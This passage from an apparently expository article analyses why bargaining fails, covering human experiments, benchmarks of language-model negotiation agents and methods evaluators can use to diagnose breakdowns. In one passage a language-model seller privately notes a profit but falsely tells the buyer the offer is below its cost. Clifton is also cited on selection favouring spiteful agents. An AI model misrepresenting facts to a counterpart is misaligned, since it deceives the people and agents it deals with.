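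They compared forecasts made at one-second intervals from the sum alone, the offers alone and both together. A model's score is the probability that it gave a randomly chosen failed round a higher risk of failure than a randomly chosen successful round. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. None scored above about 0.75.

After the first two seconds of bargaining, forecasts based on the offers were about as good as forecasts based on the sum. At every point, forecasts that used both were better than those that used the sum alone. The offers reveal something about the sum, because informed players offered more when they had more to share. But this can't explain why adding the offers improved forecasts that already used the sum.

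Uninformed players chose their first demand without knowing the sum or seeing the other player's position, so it can't contain information about either. Each extra dollar in that demand was associated with a chance of a deal about five percentage points lower and, when there was a deal, a payment only about 3.5 cents higher. An average deal paid uninformed players $1.49, so the lower chance of a deal cost them more than 7 cents a round, while the higher payments gained them only about 2 cents.

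Opening with a high demand therefore looks more like a mistake or a personal preference than a sensible gamble. Camerer and colleagues caution that their forecasts don't establish causes. People who start high may also be more stubborn later, and that stubbornness, rather than the high opening demand, could prevent a deal.

If so, the experiment had more private information than the researchers assigned. They chose the sum, but not how stubborn each player was or how unfair a deal each would tolerate. Someone who would rather get nothing than accept $1 from a partner who might be keeping $5 has a higher reservation value than the theory assumes. The other player has to guess that value too, and the offers give that player and the researcher some clues.

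Other features point to miscoordination. Deals were more likely when a player's position was exactly half of one of the possible sums, but not when the two players had settled on halves of different sums, such as $2 and $3.

Camerer and colleagues observe that if players knew which features predicted failure, they should change their behaviour to avoid it, and the features would then stop predicting it. Gartzke made essentially the same argument about war. But the offers predicted failures even though both players could see them, which suggests that people don't make full use of the information they share.

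That is weaker evidence against Gartzke than it might seem. The players had only ten seconds, which left little time to notice a warning sign and respond. Forecasting near the end is also easy, because players whose positions are still far apart are unlikely to reach a deal. Gartzke's argument is about forecasts made before the parties have committed themselves. In the earlier strike example, anyone who saw the company refuse $220 could predict the strike, but by then it was too late to avoid it.

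### How much remains unpredictable

A forecaster who always predicted a deal in these experiments would have been right about 61% of the time. One who knew the sum could have been right about 65% of the time at best, by predicting failure at $1 and $2 and a deal at every other amount. In the corrected model, by contrast, knowing the responder's cost raised accuracy from 70% to 100%.

Human error explains only part of this difference. Even in the equilibrium where players always split equally, the sum determines only the risk of failure, so knowing it raises accuracy from 64% to only 74%. In the corrected model, the private information determines the outcome only because its rules are so simple.

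It's harder to say what share of the failures private information caused. The observed failure rate was 39%, close to the 36% predicted if players always split equally. The two rates are close partly because there were fewer failures than predicted at $1 and $2 and more at $3 and above, and these differences cancel out in the average. The similarity therefore doesn't show that private information explains nearly all the failures.

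Bargaining also fails in experiments where theory predicts no failures. Alvin Roth and colleagues had people bargain over points that were worth different amounts of money to each player. Camerer and colleagues report that between 10% and 20% of these negotiations failed, often because one player wanted to divide the points equally and the other wanted to divide the money equally. The 19% failure rate at $6 falls within this range. If the same causes produced 10 to 20 percentage points of the 39% failure rate, they would account for roughly a quarter to a half of the failures. This estimate is rough because private information might make these disagreements more or less common.

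People can also reach agreement more often than theory predicts. They typically did so in experiments that Camerer and colleagues describe, where both sides had private information and could talk face to face or exchange messages. When players could make only a single offer, they failed to agree more often, and the theory's main predictions held surprisingly well. So we can't measure human error by subtracting the failures that private information should cause from the total, because honesty or concern for the other player may have prevented some of those failures.

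Knowing each player's beliefs would help separate these causes. Dustin Tingley and Stephanie Wang (2010) studied how beliefs change during a crisis game in which both sides have private information. Suppose an uninformed player holds out for $3 when the sum is $4. If the player thought the sum was probably $6, private information could explain the failure to agree. If the player had worked out that it was $4, a mistake or a refusal to accept less than $3 is the more likely explanation.

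## Experiments with bargaining language-model agents

Experimenters have more control over a language-model agent than over a human player. They can assign its reservation value. They can also replay the same encounter with a different model to measure how much the breakdown rate depends on the agent, or give the agent the other side's private information to measure how much the rate depends on private information.

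### The same hidden values with different agents

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, tested 13 models on their framework, TERMS-Bench. Each model bargained over a single price in 1,800 encounters, half as the buyer and half as the seller. Its simulated counterpart had a hidden type, made up of a reservation value, a level of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). The model had to infer this type from offers and messages, while the researchers could see it throughout. Separate rules determined the counterpart's offers and decisions, and GPT-5.2 worded its messages.

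A deal was possible in 1,200 of the 1,800 encounters. Twelve of the 13 models closed at least 95% of those deals, while GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, closed only 52%. The researchers also tested simple agents with no language model, which gave up a fixed percentage of their remaining room with every offer. These are some of the results, with failed deals counting as zero gain:

| Agent | Possible deals closed | Share of the available gain captured |
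|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 19% |
| Fixed rule, giving up 30% each time | 99.9% | 39% |
| Fixed rule, giving up 1% each time | 92.2% | 27% |

All of these agents faced the same encounters with the same hidden types, so private information can't explain why one of them failed 48% of the time and others almost never did. The fixed rules make no inferences about the counterpart, yet even the rule that conceded least closed far more deals than GPT-4o-mini. The simulated counterpart tended to concede as the rounds passed, so an agent that barely changed its offer would usually still get an acceptable price. Real counterparts may concede less, and breakdown rates against them could be higher.

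In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, five models from 2025 bargained with each other instead of with a simulation. Each model played both roles, buyer and seller, against every model, including a copy of itself, over the same 600 products, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. A deal was possible for 400 of the products.

When a deal was possible, how often negotiations broke down depended on the model and its role. As a buyer, OpenAI's o3 closed 98.0% of these deals, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest buyer, closed 86.4%. The models differed less as sellers, closing between 91.7% and 95.6%. The buyer's hidden value also affected the rate, but mainly for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the researchers split the negotiations into five groups by that value, o3 closed between 97% and 99% of possible deals in every group, while Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 80% in its worst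 group and 90% in the group with the highest values.

Among the buyers, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to reach a deal most often, even though it conceded fastest and captured the smallest share of the gain, so its failures didn't come from driving too hard a bargain. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, much higher than the other models, but still had the highest deal rate because it then came down quickly. In the corrected model, a larger demand means a greater risk of a fight, but the proposer can't lower its demand after a refusal. When agents can make several offers, a high opening demand is a much less reliable warning sign.

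The study also trained an open model, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, in two stages, and tested it as a seller against GPT-4.1 before training and after each stage. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate records of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself, and its deal rate fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. In the second stage, it bargained against GPT-4.1 with a reward that could increase if it made a deal but not if it walked away, and its deal rate rose to 99.0%. The products, opponent and bargaining rules were the same in all three tests.

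The half-trained seller captured less of the available gain than it had before training, so its demands were not a sensible gamble like the proposer's demand for $69 in the $100 example. Before training, the model captured 39% of the available gain in the deals it made, or 38% counting failures as zero. After the first stage, trained sellers averaged no more than 68% in completed deals in any price group. Half of this seller's possible deals failed, so it can't have captured more than about 34% overall. The change came from training it to imitate another model, but an outsider who saw only its record might have blamed unusually high uncertainty about buyers, or even hostility.

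### Dividing up the lost value

Zhang and colleagues also tried to separate the reasons why an agent gains less than it could. They first measured its average gain when it had to infer the counterpart's type. They then replayed the encounters and gave it the exact probability of each type, calculated from the bargaining so far. In a third version, they told it the actual type. Finally, they used the simulator's rules to calculate a reference strategy as an estimate of the best possible play.

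Suppose an agent gains $30 on average by itself, $33 when given the correct probabilities and $45 when told the type, while the reference strategy gains $50. Poor inference accounts for $3 (15%) of the agent's $20 shortfall, because the correct probabilities add that much. Another $12 (60%) comes from uncertainty that remains even after perfect inference, and the last $5 (25%) comes from failing to act well on what it knows.

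Fearon's explanation concerns only the middle part. A rational party would draw the right conclusions from the evidence and act on them, so it would lose nothing to the other two causes. The results for four models were very different:

| Agent | Poor inference | Remaining uncertainty | Failure to act on what is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
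| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |

GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse when given the correct probabilities, and even knowing the counterpart's type recovered only about 2% of what it had lost. Private information is therefore unlikely to be the main reason it failed to close so many deals. Claude Opus 4.7 also gained almost nothing from the probabilities, but it outperformed the reference strategy when it knew the counterpart's type. The last figure for Opus 4.7 can be negative because the reference strategy is only an approximation.

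The percentages cover bad prices as well as failed deals. Opus 4.7 closed 98% of possible deals even without help, so uncertainty mostly worsened the prices it got. The 1% figure does not show that its own inferences were accurate, because an agent that ignores probabilities gains nothing from better ones, even if its own estimates are poor.

### A benchmark in which every deal succeeds

Liang and Xu compared their agents with an equilibrium in which private information delays some agreements but prevents none. The buyer knows whether demand for a product will be high or low, and the seller considers the two equally likely. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. If the seller moves first in this equilibrium, a high-demand buyer accepts its opening offer. A low-demand buyer refuses and makes a counteroffer, and they settle in the second round. If the buyer moves first,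 its offer reveals whether demand will be high or low, and they settle at once.

In the main part of the study, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained with copies of themselves in 2,160 negotiations. Only 24 ended without a deal. The weakest model from each company accounted for 23 of those failures in total, and a mid-range model for the other. The three strongest models always reached a deal.

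The buyer's hidden type helped to predict failure, since 19 of the 24 failed negotiations involved a low-demand buyer. But more than 98% of negotiations with low-demand buyers succeeded, so even someone who knew the buyer's type would be right most often by predicting a deal every time.

In the benchmark, rational parties with the same private information always agree, so private information alone doesn't explain the 24 failures. The weaker models' lack of skill is the obvious candidate, though private information may still have contributed by making the problem harder for them. The strongest models took an average of 3.25 rounds to agree, compared with 2.75 for the weakest, but settled on more valuable contracts.

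### Telling agents each other's values

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) varied how much the agents knew about each other. They tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In one experiment, two copies of a model bargained over a single item, with a limit of two, four or six messages. The experiment used 15 combinations of a seller's cost and a buyer's value, all of which allowed a worthwhile deal. Under each set of conditions, each model completed 30 negotiations, two for each combination, with the seller moving first in one and the buyer in the other.

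There were three levels of disclosure:

- **Least:** each agent knows its own value or cost, and that both numbers come from a range of 20 to 100.
- **Coarse:** each agent also knows that some price would benefit both of them.
- **Full:** each agent knows both numbers exactly.

Every encounter offered a worthwhile deal, but agents with the least information had reason to think that half did not. Comparing coarse with full disclosure avoids this problem and isolates the effect of knowing the exact values.

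Full disclosure raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93.3% with a limit of four messages, and Grok 4.7's from 80% to 100% with a limit of six. Fearon's explanation predicts these increases. GPT-5.1's breakdowns fell from nine to two, and private information about values can't have caused the remaining two.

The way agents divided the gain also fits the theory. In the $100 example, a proposer that knows the responder's cost takes nearly the whole bargaining range. When GPT-5.1 sellers made the only offer, they took an average of 68.8% of the gain in completed deals under coarse disclosure and 97.3% under full disclosure. Grok 4.7's agreements at six messages also became more unequal under full disclosure, where their average balance score was about the same as that of a 96% to 4% split.

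These increases in agreement could be partly due to chance. They amount to seven extra deals for GPT-5.1 and six for Grok 4.7, and the experiment covered 30 combinations of model and message limit. The researchers did not repeat negotiations under identical conditions, and they note that their confidence intervals reflect differences between items, not variation in a model's answers to the same input.

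Disclosure may also have prevented mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a price that would have lost it money in 8 of 90 negotiations with the least information and 5 of 90 with coarse information, but never with full information. In one case, a buyer that valued the item at $41.40 tried to accept a price of $55, even though it had written in its private notes that it should reject the offer. The software blocked the sale, and neither side gained anything. The seller's cost was $35, so a lower price could have benefited both sides. The failure to trade was therefore a breakdown, but its immediate cause was the buyer's error.

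Another failed sale involved both private information and an apparent error. A Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of $22.40, and a GPT-5.1 buyer valued the item at $26.60. When the buyer offered $25, the seller wrote in its private notes that it would make a profit of $2.60, but it told the buyer that $25 was below its cost and asked for $34. The buyer concluded that the cost was probably a little above $25 and raised its offer to $26. The seller refused, and there were no messages left.

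The seller's false claim is a clear example of the incentive to misrepresent. But private information doesn't explain the last refusal, because the seller had been told its own cost and gave up a $3.60 profit and got nothing in return. Erdogan and colleagues caution that the example doesn't show that the model intended to deceive, or that the claim changed what the buyer did.

### Trades that fail with nothing hidden

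Erdogan and colleagues also ran auctions, in which full disclosure had the opposite effect. Three buyers and three sellers each submit one price without seeing anyone else's. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. The pairs trade in that order, each at the midpoint of its two prices, until a bid is lower than the asking price it is paired with. Under coarse disclosure, the agents know how the buyers rank by value and the sellers by cost. Under full disclosure, they know every value and cost exactly.

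Across 30 markets, nine of the ten models realised less of the available gain under full disclosure than under coarse disclosure:

| Model | Gain realised with coarse disclosure | Gain realised with full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

The auction still paired the right buyers and sellers. If every worthwhile pair had traded, the pairings would have realised more than 99% of the available gain under either level of disclosure. The trades failed because buyers bid less than sellers asked.

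For example, suppose a buyer values an item at $80, the seller's cost is $30, and both know this. Both would gain from trading at any price in between, but neither knows which price the other has in mind. The buyer bids $45 because it knows the seller would still gain at that price, the seller asks for $65 because it knows the same about the buyer, and they don't trade. With less information, the buyer might have bid $70 and the seller asked for $40, and they would have traded at $55.

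Under full disclosure, no agent has private information about values or costs, yet trades worth a third of the available gain can still fail. An evaluator therefore can't assume that hidden information caused every failed trade. Miscoordination explains these failures better, since a wider range of acceptable prices leaves more room for incompatible guesses. Consistent with this, full disclosure reduced the number of trades for nine models in markets where even the least valuable worthwhile trade offered a gain of $35 to $50, but increased it for several models where that trade offered only $2 to $8.

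Private information could not explain why more trades failed when agents knew more about each other, even if each agent's planned bid counted as private information. Parties that choose prices simultaneously never know each other's plans, so by that definition private information would be present in every auction, successful or not.

The effect of disclosure also depends on who proposes the deal. In a third experiment, two agents exchanged quantities of different goods. With two goods, full disclosure reduced GPT-6 Sol's realised gain from 97.7% to 90.8% but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. The researchers then tested four models with a mediator, a third copy of the model that proposed an exchange for both agents to accept or reject. When the mediator had full information, the agents came close to the maximum gain. When they negotiated directly in the same markets, they did better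 with coarse information. Like Fey and Ramsay's imaginary clerk, the mediator could use exact values to find a good agreement without letting either side exploit them.

### Agents that trade for real people

Agents have also traded real belongings. Erdogan and colleagues describe Project Deal, a marketplace that Anthropic ran for a week in December 2025, in which Claude agents bargained on behalf of about seventy people. Participants told their agents what they wanted to buy or sell, what prices they hoped for or would accept, and how to negotiate. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total, and the participants then exchanged the goods. Liang and Xu add that more capable agents got higher prices when selling and lower prices when buying.

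To calculate the breakdown rate, a researcher would need to know how many worthwhile trades the agents failed to make, as well as how many deals they made. The participants' instructions would help, since they included price limits, but these may not be true reservation values. Someone who tells an agent to pay no more than $50 for a bicycle might be willing to pay $52. This problem doesn't arise in the experiments, because the assigned value determines the agent's payoff.

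People also give their agents different instructions. Liang and Xu cite work by Imas and colleagues, who found that outcomes varied substantially with the person an agent represented, even when the model was the same. An agent's counterpart can't see its instructions, so they are another form of private information. Erdogan and colleagues also cite Anthropic's August 2026 post on multi-agent systems, among research suggesting that capable agents do not necessarily coordinate well.

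### Do these agents have rational expectations?

Gartzke's argument requires parties whose beliefs are right on average. The best models come close to this standard if they are judged only by whether they agree when they should. In TERMS-Bench, twelve models closed nearly every possible deal. In the 600 encounters where no deal could benefit both sides, twelve of the 13 models never agreed to a deal, and the other agreed once.

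Agents in TERMS-Bench reported their estimates of the counterpart's type as they bargained. Each new offer gave them more evidence, but for every frontier model, the overall error in these estimates stayed the same or grew over ten rounds.

Every model also captured less of the gain when the counterpart's messages contained useful clues about its stance. The difference ranged from about 1 to 6 percentage points and was statistically significant for nine of the 13 models. An ideal decision-maker in this simulation could not do worse with extra clues, because it could ignore them. Zhang and colleagues found that friendly messages led agents to concede too much, a consistent error in one direction that rational expectations rule out.

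The auctions suggest that agents also misjudge each other. A seller with accurate beliefs about the bids it faced would rarely ask for so much that it lost a valuable trade. Parties that choose their prices partly at random could sometimes fail to trade even with accurate beliefs, so the failures aren't conclusive evidence of misjudgement. But the losses are large, and two of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, had the largest. More capable models make fewer obvious mistakes, such as accepting loss-making contracts, but they aren't reliably better at judging what others will do.

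Unlike Gartzke's archer, agents in the main experiments couldn't learn from experience, because they started each encounter with no memory of previous ones. Training could take the place of experience, but only if it rewards the right behaviour. The second stage of Qwen3's training restored its deal rate by favouring agreement, but the model's share of the gain fell back to about its starting level.

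These agents therefore don't meet the condition that the argument for unpredictability depends on, and knowing which model is bargaining can help predict how often deals will fail. The prompts that Erdogan and colleagues used refer to the counterpart only as the other agent, so an evaluator who knows which models are playing has information that the agents lack. An evaluator who knows that GPT-4o-mini is bargaining in TERMS-Bench can expect it to miss about half of the possible deals, but would need more information to predict which ones.

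## What an evaluator can infer from public features and outcomes

Suppose an evaluator has a log of encounters between AI agents. The log records the public features of each encounter and whether the agents made a deal or fought, but nothing about their private information or reasoning.

The evaluator can diagnose the fights by comparing how probable the log would be under each possible cause. If the log is three times as probable under hostility as under private information, the odds of hostility relative to private information triple. If it is equally probable under both, the odds stay the same, however long the log is.

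### Three causes that produce the same record

In the corrected model, a proposer has a cost of $20 and faces responders whose hidden costs are between $0 and $50. The proposer demands $65, and 30% of responders fight.

Two different populations of responders would produce the same log of demands and outcomes. In both, fighting costs every responder $15, and the proposer knows this. In the first, 30% of responders are hostile and fight whatever the offer. In the second, nobody is hostile, but each responder has a 30% chance of rejecting an offer by mistake. The proposer's best demand in both is $65, the most an ordinary responder will accept. The proposer gets a deal 70% of the time and a fight 30% of the time, for an average payoff of $54.50 in both populations.

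The proposer in the first population doesn't know which responders are hostile, but identifying them for the proposer wouldn't prevent any fights, because hostile responders refuse every offer. In the corrected model, telling the proposer each responder's cost would prevent every fight.

Under all three causes, each encounter in the log has a 0.3 probability of ending in a fight and a 0.7 probability of ending in a deal. An evaluator with ten thousand encounters at these settings could estimate the 30% rate very precisely but still couldn't tell from it why the agents fight.

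The breakdown rates in this section include fights with responders that refuse every offer. These fights are not strictly breakdowns, because no split would have satisfied both sides, but an evaluator who calculates the bargaining range from the stakes and the costs will count them as breakdowns.

### One fight, and three in a row

An evaluator who calls an agent hostile because it fought repeats the circular reasoning that Gartzke warned historians about. How much the evaluator can infer from one fight depends on how common hostility was to begin with.

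Suppose that 5% of pairs of agents always fight, while private information makes the rest fight 30% of the time. Of 1,000 pairs, 50 always fight, and about 285 of the other 950 will fight in their first encounter. An evaluator who picks one of these 335 fights at random has only a 15% chance of finding a pair that always fights. If the same pairs meet again, with new private values each time, the other pairs gradually drop out:

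| Fights in a row | Pairs that always fight | Other pairs that have fought every time | Chance that such a pair always fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 285 | 15% |
| 2 | 50 | 86 | 37% |
| 3 | 50 | 26 | 66% |
| 4 | 50 | 8 | 87% |

A single deal shows that a pair doesn't always fight. Three fights in a row make hostility more likely than not, but an evaluator who judged the pair hostile on that basis would still be wrong about a third of the time.

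These figures depend heavily on the assumption that 5% of pairs always fight. If only 1% do, three fights in a row raise the probability that a pair is one of them to 27%. If 20% do, the probability rises to 90%. Knowing how developers trained the agents may help an evaluator estimate the starting figure. Clifton points out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that selecting agents by how well they do relative to their opponents can favour spite, because an agent can rank higher by giving up some of its own payoff to hurt an opponent more.

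The table also assumes that the responder's cost changes between encounters. If it stays the same, a low-cost responder that refused $65 once will refuse it every time. Three fights then reveal no more than one did, and the probability of hostility stays at 15%.

That is only true if the proposer keeps repeating its demand. A proposer that remembers the first fight knows that the responder's cost is below $15. Since its own cost is $20, its best demand is now $50, which every such responder will accept. The fights should then stop, so a second one would point strongly to hostility or error. But a responder that expects a better offer after a fight has a reason to fight the first time, even if its cost is high. Before interpreting a run of fights, the evaluator therefore needs to know whether private values carry over between encounters and whether the agents remember earlier ones.

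Repeated encounters also help an evaluator distinguish the two populations that have no hidden costs. If 30% of responders are hostile, about 300 of 1,000 pairs will fight three times in a row. If every responder makes mistakes 30% of the time, about 27 will. But the test can't always distinguish hostility from error, because it only separates lasting causes from temporary ones. An agent that consistently misreads the rules will also fight every time.

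### Changing the cost of a fight

An evaluator who can change the settings can also separate the causes by raising the proposer's known cost, say, from $20 to $40. In the corrected model, the proposer then lowers its demand to $55 and the breakdown rate falls to 10%. The rate stays at 30% if the breakdowns come from responders that always fight, or from responders that refuse by mistake at a rate that doesn't depend on the proposer's cost.

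Not every change of settings helps:

| Setting | Hidden costs | 30% always fight | 30% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Proposer's chance of winning rises to 70% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Proposer's cost rises to $40 | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Proposer's cost rises to $50 | 0% | 30% | 30% |

The number of encounters needed to tell the causes apart depends on how much each result changes the odds. When the proposer's cost is $40, the probability of a deal is 0.9 if hidden costs are the cause and 0.7 if hostility is. Each deal therefore multiplies the odds in favour of hidden costs by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and each fight multiplies them by 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33.

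If hidden costs are the true cause, 26 encounters will produce an average of 2.6 fights and 23.4 deals. Starting from even odds, that gives

1.29^23.4 × (1/3)^2.6 ≈ 20

or odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of hidden costs. If 30% of responders always fight instead, it takes about 20 encounters on average to reach the same odds in favour of hostility.

An evaluator may get weaker evidence than the average. In 26 encounters, two fights would give odds of 46 to 1 in favour of hidden costs, three would give 12 to 1, and five would leave the odds roughly even. Even when hidden costs are the only cause, there is about an 11% chance of five or more fights.

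Raising the proposer's cost to $50 would be a more efficient test, because the model then predicts no fights. Nine deals in a row would give odds of 25 to 1 in favour of hidden costs. A single fight would refute the model, but real agents make occasional mistakes, so the evaluator should allow for a small error rate before rejecting it.

If breakdowns become less frequent when the cost of fighting rises, that doesn't prove private information caused them, because higher costs can also prevent fights caused by commitment problems. Suppose a proposer expects that settling today will cost it $30 in later bargaining, and the responder can neither commit to preventing that loss nor compensate the proposer for it now. The proposer will fight if fighting costs $20 and settle if it costs $40, even though neither side has private information.

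### A result for any distribution of costs

The predicted fall from 30% to 10% assumes that responders' hidden costs are spread evenly between $0 and $50, and an evaluator may not know whether they are. Coletta and Gartzke noted that the probability of war in Fearon's model falls as the proposer's cost rises. For any fixed distribution of responders' costs, a higher cost to the proposer never raises the breakdown rate, though it may leave it unchanged.

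The proof assumes only that the proposer picks the demand that is best for it. For any demand, let *f* be the share of responders that fight, and let *D* be the proposer's average payoff before subtracting its own cost of fighting, *a*. Its average payoff after subtracting that cost is *D* − *fa*. For a given demand, *D* and *f* don't depend on *a*, because a responder considers only its own payoff when deciding whether to accept.

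Now compare a low cost *a*₁ with a high cost *a*₂. Let the proposer's best demand have the values *D*₁ and *f*₁ at the low cost, and *D*₂ and *f*₂ at the high cost. Since each demand is at least as good as the other at its own cost,

*D*₁ − *f*₁*a*₁ ≥ *D*₂ − *f*₂*a*₁

*D*₂ − *f*₂*a*₂ ≥ *D*₁ − *f*₁*a*₂

Adding the two lines and cancelling *D*₁ and *D*₂ leaves

(*f*₁ − *f*₂)(*a*₂ − *a*₁) ≥ 0

Because *a*₂ is greater than *a*₁, *f*₁ must be at least as large as *f*₂. A higher cost makes demands that provoke more fights less attractive relative to the others, so raising it never gives the proposer a reason to switch to one of them.

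The result allows the rate of fighting to stay the same when the proposer's cost of fighting rises. Suppose fighting costs 30% of responders nothing and the rest $50. The proposer does best to demand $100 whether its own cost is $20 or $40, and the 30% with no cost fight. It would switch to the safe demand of $50 only if fighting cost it more than about $117. An evaluator who raised the proposer's cost from $20 to $40 would see no change, just as if 30% of responders always fought.

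If the test shows a fall in the rate, that is evidence against fixed hostility and a fixed rate of error, whatever the distribution of costs. A rise is evidence against this kind of private information. If the rate doesn't change, the evaluator can't rule out any of the three causes without knowing more about the responders.

Milder hostility is harder to detect because, as the $100 example showed, it can affect a responder's choices just as a lower cost would. If some responders secretly enjoy fighting a little, the result applies to their reservation values as it does to hidden costs. The rate of fighting may fall when the proposer's cost rises, even though the fights would not have happened if responders did not enjoy fighting.

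A proposer can also have a taste for fighting. If fighting costs it $20 but it enjoys the fight as much as an extra $10, it will behave as though its cost were $10. If responders' hidden costs are spread evenly between $0 and $50, the breakdown rate is then 40%. Raising the proposer's actual cost to $40 lowers the rate to 20%. An evaluator who knew the distribution of responders' costs would expect rates of 30% and 10% from a proposer with no taste for fighting, and could infer the taste from the difference. But a proposer without the taste would also produce rates of 40% and 20% if a fifth of responders had a cost of $0, a fifth had a cost of $20 and the rest had a cost of $36. The proposer's demands would differ between the two cases, but an evaluator with only a log of outcomes wouldn't see them.

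In Clifton's account, a spiteful agent still loses from a conflict, but the harm to its opponent partly makes up for that loss. Spite therefore narrows the range of outcomes that both sides prefer to fighting, which makes breakdowns from private information more likely. There may be no single answer to whether spite or private information caused such a breakdown, because removing either could have prevented it.

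### When the agents believe something else

The main weakness of these predictions is that they depend on the agents' beliefs, which may not match the designer's settings. Suppose the designer raises the proposer's cost to $40 and leaves the responders' costs between $0 and $50. The proposer learns that fighting has become more expensive and assumes that this applies to everyone, so it believes responders' costs range up to $80. It demands $70 instead of $55, and 40% of responders fight. The breakdown rate rises from 30% to 40%, even though hidden costs cause every fight.

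The result holds even if the proposer's beliefs are inaccurate, as long as they don't change. A proposer that always overestimates responders' costs will fight more often than it should, but raising its own cost will never make it demand more. The result can fail if the change in settings also changes what the proposer believes about its opponent.

Bargaining models usually assume that the parties start from the same beliefs. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda on preventing conflict between AI systems, suggests that this assumption may be "particularly unrealistic in the case of costs." It also warns that some AI systems may follow a complicated set of rules of thumb that no simple description of their goals would capture. Raising the cost of a fight might then not change what such a system demands, or might change it in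 ways unrelated to the system's interests.

An evaluator can check for this if the log includes demands. In the corrected model, doubling the proposer's cost lowers its demand by $10. If the demand stays the same, the proposer may not have taken the new cost into account, and an unchanged breakdown rate is weak evidence about the responders. An unchanged demand doesn't prove a mistake, though, because the proposer that demanded $100 in the example above was right to keep its demand the same.

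The rules of the encounter can also reverse a prediction. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) models two parties that keep escalating until one concedes or a disaster outside their control occurs. The party that concedes gets a payoff of 1, and the other gets 1 plus whatever winning is worth to it. A disaster leaves both with nothing. Each party has a private estimate of what winning is worth to it, and those with higher estimates hold out longer.

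Suppose each party's estimate of its own stakes is equally likely to be any value between 0.25 and 0.75. Under the equilibrium that Sorokin and Winter use, there is an 84% chance that someone concedes in time to keep the peace. If both parties learn more about their own stakes, so that the estimates range from 0 to 1 with the same average, the chance of peace rises to 87%, because a party that discovers it has little to gain gives up early and one concession is enough to end the confrontation. If the stakes then double, so that the estimates range from 0 to 2, the chance falls to 79%.

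Both parties have better private information in the second case than in the first, and they end in disaster less often. An evaluator who expected more private information to mean more breakdowns would misread such a log. The effect can also depend on which party learns. When the two parties already differ, giving only one of them better information about its own stakes can make peace less likely.

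### Which outcomes could private information produce?

An evaluator often doesn't know what the agents knew about each other, but may still be able to work out which breakdown rates private information could produce. Bergemann and Morris (2016) developed a method for such questions in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*. They split a game into a basic game and an information structure. The basic game consists of the possible actions, the payoffs and the players' shared beliefs about whatever is uncertain. The information structure consists of the signals each player receives before acting.

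Their method describes every outcome that could occur in equilibrium if the players have at least the information the analyst knows about. To find these outcomes, the analyst imagines a mediator who knows everything and privately recommends an action to each player. A set of recommendations is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by ignoring its advice, given what it already knows and what it can infer from the advice. *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (2017) states the central result that an outcome can arise under some additional information if and only if it is a Bayes correlated equilibrium. An analyst can therefore use the concept to study an auction without knowing what the bidders knew.

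*Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021) explains that it is as if this mediator already knows the parties' private information, so the mediator doesn't need to ask them for it, as Fey and Ramsay's clerk does. The paper also extends the idea to games with several stages, such as a demand followed by a response, including versions that rule out threats a player would not carry out.

To illustrate the method with the $100 example, suppose 500 of 1,000 responders have a cost of $5 and the other 500 have a cost of $20. As before, nobody fights if the proposer knows each responder's cost, or if it knows only these numbers and makes the safe demand of $54.

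If the proposer has partial information about the responders' costs, there can be many fights. The proposer is willing to demand $69 as long as no more than about 38.5% of the responders it might be facing have the low cost. The mediator can therefore recommend $69 against all 500 high-cost responders and up to 312 of the low-cost ones. A proposer that receives this advice knows it has a 38.4% chance of a fight, but it still does slightly better by demanding $69 than $54. If the mediator included one more low-cost responder, the proposer would do better to demand $54. Whatever the proposer learns about the responders' costs, there can be at most 312 fights, so the breakdown rate must be between 0% and about 31%.

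No real mediator is needed. The proposer might simply have a clue that identifies 188 of the low-cost responders and misses the rest.

An evaluator who found a breakdown rate of 45% in a large sample could conclude that something other than private information about these costs contributed to the breakdowns, possibly hostility, error or a mistaken belief about the mix of responders. A rate of 30% would rule out very little, because it could come from a proposer with the right sort of partial clue or from a population in which 30% of responders always fight. A rate of zero is also consistent with private information, since a proposer that knows nothing about individual responders gets into no fights.

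Bergemann and Morris showed that more information reduces the set of possible outcomes, in a sense they define. For instance, if the evaluator knows that the proposer can recognise at least 300 of the low-cost responders, no more than 200 can end up in a fight, and the highest possible rate falls from 31% to 20%. Finding out what the agents could see about each other therefore improves a diagnosis, even if the evaluator never learns their private values.

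The method gives a range of outcomes but doesn't rank them by likelihood, because the analyst makes no assumption about which information structure the players probably have. It takes the payoffs as known and assumes that players share the same initial beliefs and respond rationally to them. An agent that enjoys fighting, or misjudges how many low-cost responders there are, is playing a different basic game from the one analyzed.

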